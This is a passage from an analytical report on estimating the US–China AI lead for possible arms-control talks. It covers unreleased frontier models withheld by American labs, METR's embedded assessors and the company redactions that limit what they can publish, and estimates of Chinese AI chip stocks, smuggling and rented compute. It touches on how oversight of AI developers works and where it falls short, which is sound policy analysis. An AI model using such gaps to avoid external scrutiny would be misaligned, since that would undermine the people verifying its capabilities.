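Each side knows how long it delays releasing its own models but has to guess the other's delay. Suppose the leader's released models are seven months ahead, and the true delays are four months for the leader and one month for the follower. The actual lead is then 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 months. If the leader assumes that its rival releases everything at once, it estimates a lead of 7 + 4 − 0 = 11 months. If the follower assumes that the leader waits only two months, it estimates 7 + 2 − 1 = 8. Each side overrates its own position, and this kind of disagreement makes a deal harder.

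A change in release policy alone can also change the public gap. Suppose the leader stops releasing models in January, and its rival, seven months behind, keeps advancing at its usual pace. In August the rival matches the leader's last public model, and soon afterwards passes it. Public tests would then put the rival ahead, even if the leader's private models had improved as fast as ever.

### What American companies hold back

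Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not make it generally available. Because the model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, the company first gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could repair their own systems.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, as read from a graph. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up to between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier pace, which would fit 3.7 to 8.6 months of ordinary progress into two. DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months that same April, so the progress in one restricted model may have been about as large as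 the whole public gap.

Anthropic has since built at least one model that appears more powerful than Mythos and that it does not intend to sell. Its August risk report called it "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used both models heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic said that Model 2 improved less on Mythos than Mythos had on Opus 4.6, and that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never releases. It also said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, so even the leader may not know exactly how far ahead it is.

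In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. On September 1 it said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The delay before public release can therefore be short for a model's programming abilities and long for its hacking abilities.

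The broadest claim comes from Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said the companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The number of sources makes the basic claim credible, and neither company denied it in its reply to Mills. But "far more powerful" doesn't specify a lead in months, and people who fear a technology may describe it in strong terms.

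Results in mathematics are better evidence, because anyone with the training can check a proof. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These results set a minimum for what the companies' models could do by a given date. They are hard to convert into a lead in months, because nobody knows when a Chinese model will be able to do the same.

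### How fast the hidden models improve

The best outside evidence on internal progress comes from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

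According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI doing research work, but calls that figure substantially uncertain.

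In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that public models alone would hide much of the speed-up. Someone who looked only at them could say that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding recent internal models made that reading hard to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This increase is small next to METR's margin of error, so the internal scores are more useful for showing that the speed-up has lasted than for measuring its exact size.

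The faster a country's AI improves, the more progress each month of secrecy hides. If the leader improves twice as fast as its rival, a model it holds back for four months contains progress that would take the rival eight. METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it does not show such a difference between the two countries. Chinese companies may have sped up too.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers," which include Chinese ones. By Powell's argument, a negotiator most needs to know the speed of improvement, but a rival can see little of the evidence for it.

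Anthropic's public account of its research pace was more definite than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. METR read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below a doubling and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

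### What is known about Chinese models

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, co-founder and chief AI scientist of Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), said that the gap between American and Chinese AI "may in fact be widening" because the United States has many unreleased models (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). He warned that enthusiasm for Chinese open models could mislead people, since Chinese developers had published many of their most capable systems and American developers had not.

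Tang had not seen the American models, so this was an inference. It deserves some weight because Z.ai had listed its shares that month and had little commercial reason to call itself further behind. Later events, from Mythos Preview to the Riemann proof, have confirmed his premise that American companies hold strong models back. They don't show whether the gap has widened, because that also depends on Chinese delays. Tang seemed more optimistic by June, when he told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. If he is right, that model will arrive less than nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

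At the January conference, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of his side's computing power. A company in that position would have little capacity left to train and run a much stronger model in secret. But Lin had reason to stress the shortage if he hoped for more chips.

Some Western experts think that China has hidden models of its own. Carlos Perez, of the American security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it looks. He named Alibaba and Tencent as companies under heavy government oversight but gave no example of a secret model. By the formula, hidden Chinese models can only make the true lead smaller, and it could exceed the public gap only if American companies wait longer than Chinese companies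 to release their models.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July, imagined what Beijing might do when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Mythos. Four of the newsletter's writers put the chance that the government would keep such a model for its own use at 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent. The writer who said 45 percent pointed to China's secret weapons programs of the 1960s, and argued that a model is easier to hide than a factory because nobody outside knows what chips a data center holds. The writers who thought secrecy less likely noted that private companies had built the best models without state control. These guesses about the future are not evidence that a secret model exists.

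There are some signs that China may begin to withhold more. In July, Chinese authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). ChinaTalk reports that some Chinese developers have started keeping their weights private to make money. Moonshot said in October that it had weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights, so its staff may have had a more dangerous version than the one outsiders can test.

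Closing a model does not hide it, so it still counts towards the public gap. A ban on overseas access would do more to hide Chinese progress, because foreign testers could no longer check it openly.

So far the open releases have continued. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) wrote in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control, both of which Xi had called for in a July speech. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July with little sign of government scrutiny, and published the weights of its successor in November. This evidence is consistent with short release delays in China so far, at least among companies that publish their weights. It reveals much less about work inside ministries or the armed forces.

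### What a rival can infer from outside

A rival government that cannot see inside a laboratory can look at the laboratory's model releases, published results and staff departures, and at reports from spies, but each of these signals has more than one explanation.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new models, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the start of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had shifted more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

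If a company delays releases but keeps training, its lead in released models shrinks but its true lead does not, whereas delaying training may shrink the true lead too. An outsider who sees no new model for three months could also attribute the delay to weak results, a chip shortage or a hold-up in Washington. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported complaints from investors and executives that the American government was deciding case by case who could use frontier models.

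An example with invented numbers shows how little a rival learns when a company releases nothing. Suppose the rival thinks it equally likely that the company does or does not have a much stronger private model. It puts the chance of three months without a release at 80 percent if the model exists and 60 percent if it doesn't. After three months without a release, it should raise its estimate that the model exists from 50 percent to only 57 percent. If the company instead published a result that had a 50 percent chance of appearing if the model exists and a 5 percent chance otherwise, the estimate should rise to 91 percent.

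Published results are therefore more informative than silence, but a company chooses which ones to publish and loses only some prestige by keeping quiet. A result can also depend as much on computing power as on the model's ability. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says loosely that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public can. A proof found by thousands of copies of a model may not mean that the model is far ahead.

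Departures are harder to interpret. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," according to Fortune (2026). A rival could conclude that senior staff had seen something alarming. But Marks also pointed to incidents that were already public, and his main complaint was that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, which would worry staff whatever the size of the lead. ChinaTalk suggests that personnel may be the weak point of any secret project in China, because the country has few star researchers and they know one another. If several of them stopped publishing at once, others would notice, but the researchers could also have left for a better-paid job or a new company.

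Spies could in principle learn what the other signals leave out, and companies act as if they might. Amodei said one reason for the training delay was to improve security for model weights. METR (2026) limits information about non-public models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them only by codename. But a government that learned its rival's true position by spying could hardly cite it in a negotiation without endangering the source, and the rival could deny it. So spying may change what a government believes without giving the two sides a figure they can both use.

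### Assessors inside the companies

American companies have begun to let outsiders see some of what they hide. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed area of work.

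The companies keep some control over what the assessors publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask METR to delay publication. METR may disclose that a company has redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depend on it. This improves on the pilot study, in which companies could withdraw without anyone knowing, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

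This arrangement could partly correct the public gap. An assessor who has tested an internal model can tell the public that it exists, roughly how strong it is and how long the company has had it. Proving that a company has nothing stronger is much harder, because the assessor would have to see everything the company has. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Access is also voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the British government's AI institute.

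Beijing would have further reason for doubt because METR is an American organization that depends on the goodwill of American companies. It takes no payment from them, but it acknowledged in the pilot report that the need for good relationships had affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also said it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a baseline would require.

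Even an allied country's legislature has struggled to get the evidence. In November, a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A rival state would presumably have a weaker claim to the report.

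Chinese companies have no known equivalent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of several DeepSeek and Alibaba models, all marked as having no company involvement, so METR could study only publicly available models. If assessors reported on American models alone, outsiders would learn how long American companies wait before releasing a model but would still have to guess the Chinese delay. With a public gap of seven months, a confirmed American delay of four months and a Chinese delay of anywhere from zero to six, the true lead would be between five and eleven months.

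### Whether secrecy lasts long enough to matter

Unreleased models arguably make little difference to estimates of the lead. Information about them gets out. Mills found more than two dozen people willing to talk, and Anthropic itself disclosed Model 2. Companies also need revenue, so they have a reason to release good models quickly. OpenAI went from slowing Astra to announcing its broad release in less than three weeks. If companies in both countries hold models back for one to three months, accounting for the delay would change the gap between their public models by at most two months in either direction. Published estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 was behind ranged from two months to eight, so tests of public models would be the larger source of disagreement.

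This was probably right for most of 2025, but it is less convincing now. A leak can reveal that a model exists without showing how good it is. Release delays may also be growing: Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and does not plan to sell Model 2, and some of its employees would like to keep future models in-house. If a company never releases a model or anything as good, the gap between public models no longer indicates the true lead.

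Companies could settle part of the dispute by publishing, with each release, the date their staff first used the model and its scores at that time. These records would show the past delays between internal use and release without exposing current work. Embedded assessors could confirm the records of American companies, but someone would have to do the same in China. Past delays would be a poor guide to current ones if either side changed its policy, so a current figure would require both countries to let the same tester examine their internal models. That would expose the information Anthropic's redactions were meant to protect.

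Tang's forecast offers an easier test. If Chinese companies release a model as good as Mythos around the end of 2026 and let foreigners test it, outsiders will have a date to compare with April 7 and some evidence that Chinese delays are still short. If Beijing restricts the model to ministries and selected companies, China's delay will also have begun to matter. If no such model appears, outsiders won't be able to tell whether China has failed to build one or is hiding one.

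## How uncertain the counts of AI chips are

Negotiators who cannot compare AI models might hope to count chips instead, because companies need chips to train models and chips are harder to hide than models. Few factories can make advanced chips, customs offices record many of the shipments, and a large data center uses as much electricity as a small city. Analysts agree that the United States has several times as much compute as China, but they disagree about the ratio, partly because they can see little of China's stock and partly because Chinese companies also use chips in other countries.

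### How analysts build an estimate

No government publishes an inventory of China's AI chips, so analysts add up the ways in which chips get there:

compute stock = legal imports + domestic output + smuggled chips − retired chips

Chinese companies can also use chips that they rent abroad, and some of the chips they own sit idle. Analysts convert chip counts to H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is rated at about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100.

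Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives enough figures to roughly estimate China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. Reported smuggling came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, so that legal and domestic supply must be about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling, including unreported cases, is 660,000, which brings the total to about 1.9 million. Its 90 percent range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put China's stock between 1.5 million and 2.8 million even if the other figures were exact.

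Retired chips probably add the least uncertainty to the counts. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so old chips make up a small part of it.

Idle chips matter more when an estimate starts from use rather than supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing Chinese AI services need and then how many chips would supply it. The answer depends mainly on the share of China's chips working at a given moment, which the analysis puts at 10 to 30 percent, with 20 percent as the central figure. Changing that share by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100 equivalents. If the total is simply the computing in use divided by the working share, the central estimate would be around 3.7 million, twice the figure from adding up supplies. The total would double again at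 10 percent and fall to about 2.5 million at 30 percent. This method may also overcount, because demand may include work that Chinese companies do on rented chips.

Federal Reserve staff were more cautious, counting only verified Chinese systems and telling readers to treat the result as a lower bound because so little information about the country's computing infrastructure is public (Federal Reserve, 2026).

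### Huawei's output

Huawei's Ascend chips make up most of the Chinese AI chips that analysts track. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that China could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave the same number for advanced chips, apparently including those in smartphones. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, compared Lutnick's figure with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Later estimates from industry analysts were close to the Journal's.

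| Source | Year | Huawei's output | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Chips |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 | Chips |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Chips |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2025 | Up to 1 million | Dies |
| SemiAnalysis (forecast from September 2025) | 2026 | About 300,000 | Chips |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Chips |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | About 1.6 million | Dies |

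The Bloomberg figures in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* are for dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so a million dies could make at most 500,000 chips. Mistaking dies for chips would double the estimate of Huawei's 910C output.

Kessler may also have been counting more narrowly than the analysts were. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A chip Huawei assembled from these dies would count as a delivery, but perhaps not as Chinese production. A low number also made the export controls he ran look effective.

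The two 2026 chip forecasts differ by a factor of five, but much of the difference has an explanation. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make. SemiAnalysis expected the shortage to cut Huawei's output to about 300,000 chips unless smuggling or new Chinese factories filled the gap. A year later, Epoch AI estimated where the memory for Huawei's 1.5 million chips would come from:

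| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| A slower, more plentiful type | 750,000 |
| Old Samsung stock, and parts smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which is close to SemiAnalysis's total. SemiAnalysis was roughly right about the factories, but Huawei redesigned half its output to use memory it could get. An inspector who had checked every Chinese memory plant in 2025 could have made the same mistake.

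Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal only 880,000 H100s in computing power because most are weaker than an H100. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or as much as 6 percent at the extremes of the estimates.

### Licensed sales

The chips that Nvidia sells legally to China should be the easiest to count, because the company reports its revenue and the US government issues the export licenses. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export controls, before Washington began requiring a license for them in April 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 220,000 H100 equivalents.

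The figures for 2026 are less clear. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, began reviewing license applications for the more powerful H200 case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Center for a New American Security estimated that a cap in the rule would permit about 900,000 H200 equivalents, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*.

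*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) collects public evidence that far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese buyers than the United States licensed for sale to them. According to records that a House committee released, the Commerce Department licensed the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers in the six months from December 2025. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to build its industry on Chinese hardware, had not approved large-scale imports. It also reported that several big internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. Counting licenses would therefore add 879,000 chips to an estimate of China's stock, while counting the deliveries Reuters described would add tens of thousands.

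An H200 performs about as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the Hong Kong chips alone would raise a stock of 1.9 million by almost a third. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but an estimate for the mainland would leave these chips out. Beijing could also let them into the mainland at any time. If the two governments agreed to a freeze starting on a set date, China could raise its baseline by approving the imports in the weeks before.

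### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the most uncertain part of the supply. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' stock figures implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though the researchers called the data patchy and likely unreliable. They used these data and press reports to estimate how many chips smugglers had moved.

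| Source | Period | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modeled part of its method on CNAS's.

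Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled AI chips in two ways. It used indictments and press investigations to work out how many chips had left legal supply chains, which gave a central estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000. It then averaged random draws from the two results, which narrowed the range. That step is questionable because the two calculations rely on some of the same reporting and may share mistakes.

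Two cases account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents on Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, although the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors may or may not be in China.

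The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI puts this share between 10 and 80 percent, with a central estimate of 25 percent. If the known cases brought 150,000 H100 equivalents into China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

Trade records offer a partial check on estimates of chip smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. This makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe, but it cannot rule out the highest because it covers only one route.

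Units cause confusion here too. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, which sounds much lower than Epoch AI's 660,000. But Epoch AI's figure is in H100 equivalents, and many of the smuggled chips are newer and more powerful than an H100. Its count of actual chips is 466,000, so Tavenner is probably citing the same estimate.

### Rented computing power

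A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any. Crawford cites reports that Megaspeed and the Malaysian company Aolani provided cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these arrangements because they were generally legal.

Analysts have little evidence for estimating how much AI computing power China rents. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available for rent. That figure is a very loose upper limit on what China rents, because customers all over the world share those chips.

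The United States restricted this route on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the change was meant to stop customers from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a tiny amount compared with the stocks above. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Operators that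 already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects that losing all overseas computing would stretch this to 12 months or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If American companies kept up their pace, that delay would put Moonshot's next model about six months further behind. Moonshot may be stressing the damage in the hope of looser rules.

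Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, estimates that the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese companies would be 12 in 2027 instead of 6 if Washington enforced the limits on renting, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licenses. This implies that Chinese companies would lose about half of the compute they could otherwise expect. Rhodium's summary does not separate the effect of the limits on renting from that of the other two measures.

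### The American total and the ratio

American companies disclose more than Chinese ones, so the American total is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google alone at about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that Epoch AI credited the United States with about 75 percent of leading AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, these figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents and an American total of about 15 million. Dividing the American total by the range for China's stock gives the following ratios.

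| China's stock at the end of 2025 | United States to China |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 10 to 1 |
| 1.9 million | 8 to 1 |
| 2.8 million | 5 to 1 |

The most recent estimate, from October 2026, falls inside this range. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The ratio is about 7 to 1. China's share rises to about 18 percent if every chip counts equally, whatever its computing power. A Chinese negotiator could therefore claim nearly twice the share by counting chips, without disputing any data.

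If the two governments fixed the ratio of American to Chinese chips at 8 to 1 and the American stock stayed at 15 million, China could have about 1.9 million. If the low estimate of China's current stock is right, it could add nearly 400,000 chips, but if the high estimate is right, it would have to scrap more than 900,000.

The ratio also depends on how chips are assigned to countries. An American company may own a data center in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese customer. The chips count as American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. The 72 percent figure is based on location, while Rhodium's 6 to 1 compares the American stock with the compute available to Chinese companies, so the two figures measure different things.

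### How errors multiply

Estimates of this kind often multiply several uncertain numbers. For example, an analyst might estimate the compute in Huawei's output by multiplying the silicon wafers its suppliers process, the dies on each wafer, the share of dies that end up in working chips and the computing power of each die. Suppose the estimate is 1 million H100 equivalents, and the true value of each of the four factors could be up to 1.5 times higher or lower than the analyst's figure.

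In the worst case, all four errors are in the same direction. The product is then off by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5, so the true figure could be as low as 200,000 or as high as 5 million.

If the errors are independent, some will usually be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the squares of independent errors add, so four equal errors combine into one √4 = 2 times as large. Doubling an error on that scale squares its factor, so a factor of 1.5 becomes 1.5², or 2.25. The likely range is then about 440,000 to 2.25 million. The top is about 5 times the bottom, similar to Epoch AI's range for smuggling, where the ratio is 5.5.

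The errors in these estimates may not be independent. An analyst who is wrong about how well Chinese factories work will probably misjudge both the number of wafers and the share of working dies in the same direction. Epoch AI's model of the black market allows for such correlation by letting all the sellers do better or worse together.

An error in one estimate changes a sum proportionally less than it changes a product. If the estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips were off by a factor of 2.25 in either direction and the other 1.2 million were right, China's total would be between 1.5 million and 2.7 million, or from 20 percent below the central figure to about 45 percent above it.

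Mistakes and omissions also make the counts uncertain. On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI corrected its count of who owns the world's AI chips. It had failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other," which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5 percent. The error was equal to more than half of China's stock. Two weeks later, Epoch AI began including smuggled chips in its figures for China, which raised its central estimate of China's total by about half.

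A correct count also goes out of date. If a country's stock triples in a year, it grows by about 70 percent in six months, so negotiators who took half a year to agree on a baseline would need a new one.

### Why a count does not fix the lead

Testers who compare public models usually find Chinese models between two months and a year behind American ones. An American compute advantage of 8 to 1 would imply a longer gap if compute alone determined how good a country's models are. With its compute tripling each year, China would need nearly two years to reach the present American total. Either the chip figures are badly wrong or, more probably, other factors make up for much of China's shortfall in compute.

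H100 equivalents, the common unit for counting AI chips, measure arithmetic, but running a model also requires moving its weights in and out of memory. Nvidia's B300 can do 6.75 times as many simple operations per second as Huawei's 950DT, but it moves data only twice as fast. This unit therefore understates how good Huawei's chips are for tasks that depend on memory. Epoch AI still thinks these chips do worse in practice overall because their software is less mature. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

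Training a frontier model also requires tens of thousands of chips to work together, and they waste time if the links between them are slow. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in a rack of Nvidia's, and Huawei arguably competes best in this kind of networking. Smuggled chips are harder to combine. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and a thousand such orders scattered around a country are not equivalent to one large data center.

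A national total also doesn't show how the chips are used. Most of the world's AI compute is neither owned nor used by the leading laboratories. Even in the United States, outsiders don't know how much compute Google gives Google DeepMind, which may use from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). Companies can also move existing chips from serving customers to training new models, so the compute a country uses to train frontier models could double while its total stock stayed the same.

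Finding an algorithm that reaches the same test score with half the computing power helps a laboratory as much as doubling its chips, but customs inspections and satellite images would not reveal the gain. A freeze on chips would make such discoveries more valuable, since neither side could expand in any other way.

### The case for counting chips anyway

Despite this uncertainty, compute is probably the easiest part of the lead to check. Analysts who use different methods agree on who is ahead, and the ratios above all favor the United States by at least 5 to 1. Respectable sources have disagreed about whether test scores show a lead. A chip's arithmetic speed is also a published specification, while a comparison of test scores depends on how the benchmarks are weighted.

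Chips also leave evidence that their owners don't control. 何 explains that Epoch AI could trace exports because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Large data centers are visible from space. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and about 81,000 H100 equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Satellites work less well for small sites, and a picture of a building does not show which chips are inside.

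Some of the uncertainty should shrink without any agreement. The Supermicro case may show how many of those chips reached China. Operators that apply for licenses under the November rule will have to tell Washington about their Chinese customers, which would give the US government its first systematic record of rented compute. A companion ChinaTalk article to the demand-side study had argued that the government could not know how China was using compute without such a requirement. Figures from Chinese cloud companies on how busy their chips are would reduce the uncertainty more than any of these, because ChinaTalk's total varies by a factor of three depending on that number.

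Beijing could also publish Huawei's shipments, but other governments would want to check the figures, which might require inspections or chip registers. Huawei's shipments will matter more to the count with time. Rhodium estimates that under strict American controls the ratio in 2030 could be from 5 to 1 to 17 to 1, depending mainly on how fast China expands its own production. If that expansion succeeds, the customs records that now provide some of the best evidence will cover a shrinking share of China's stock, because chips that Huawei makes at home from Chinese parts never pass through Taiwan or a foreign port.

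## How earlier arms negotiators dealt with disputed numbers

Diplomats agreed to limit battleships in 1922, missile launchers in 1972 and tanks in 1990, each time with rivals whose claims they had reason to doubt. But more than 15 years of talks in Vienna failed to limit troops in central Europe, where the two sides' counts differed by about 150,000 men. Even after satellites settled the dispute over Soviet missiles that had alarmed Americans in the late 1950s, no agreement followed for a decade.

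### Battleships at Washington, 1921–22

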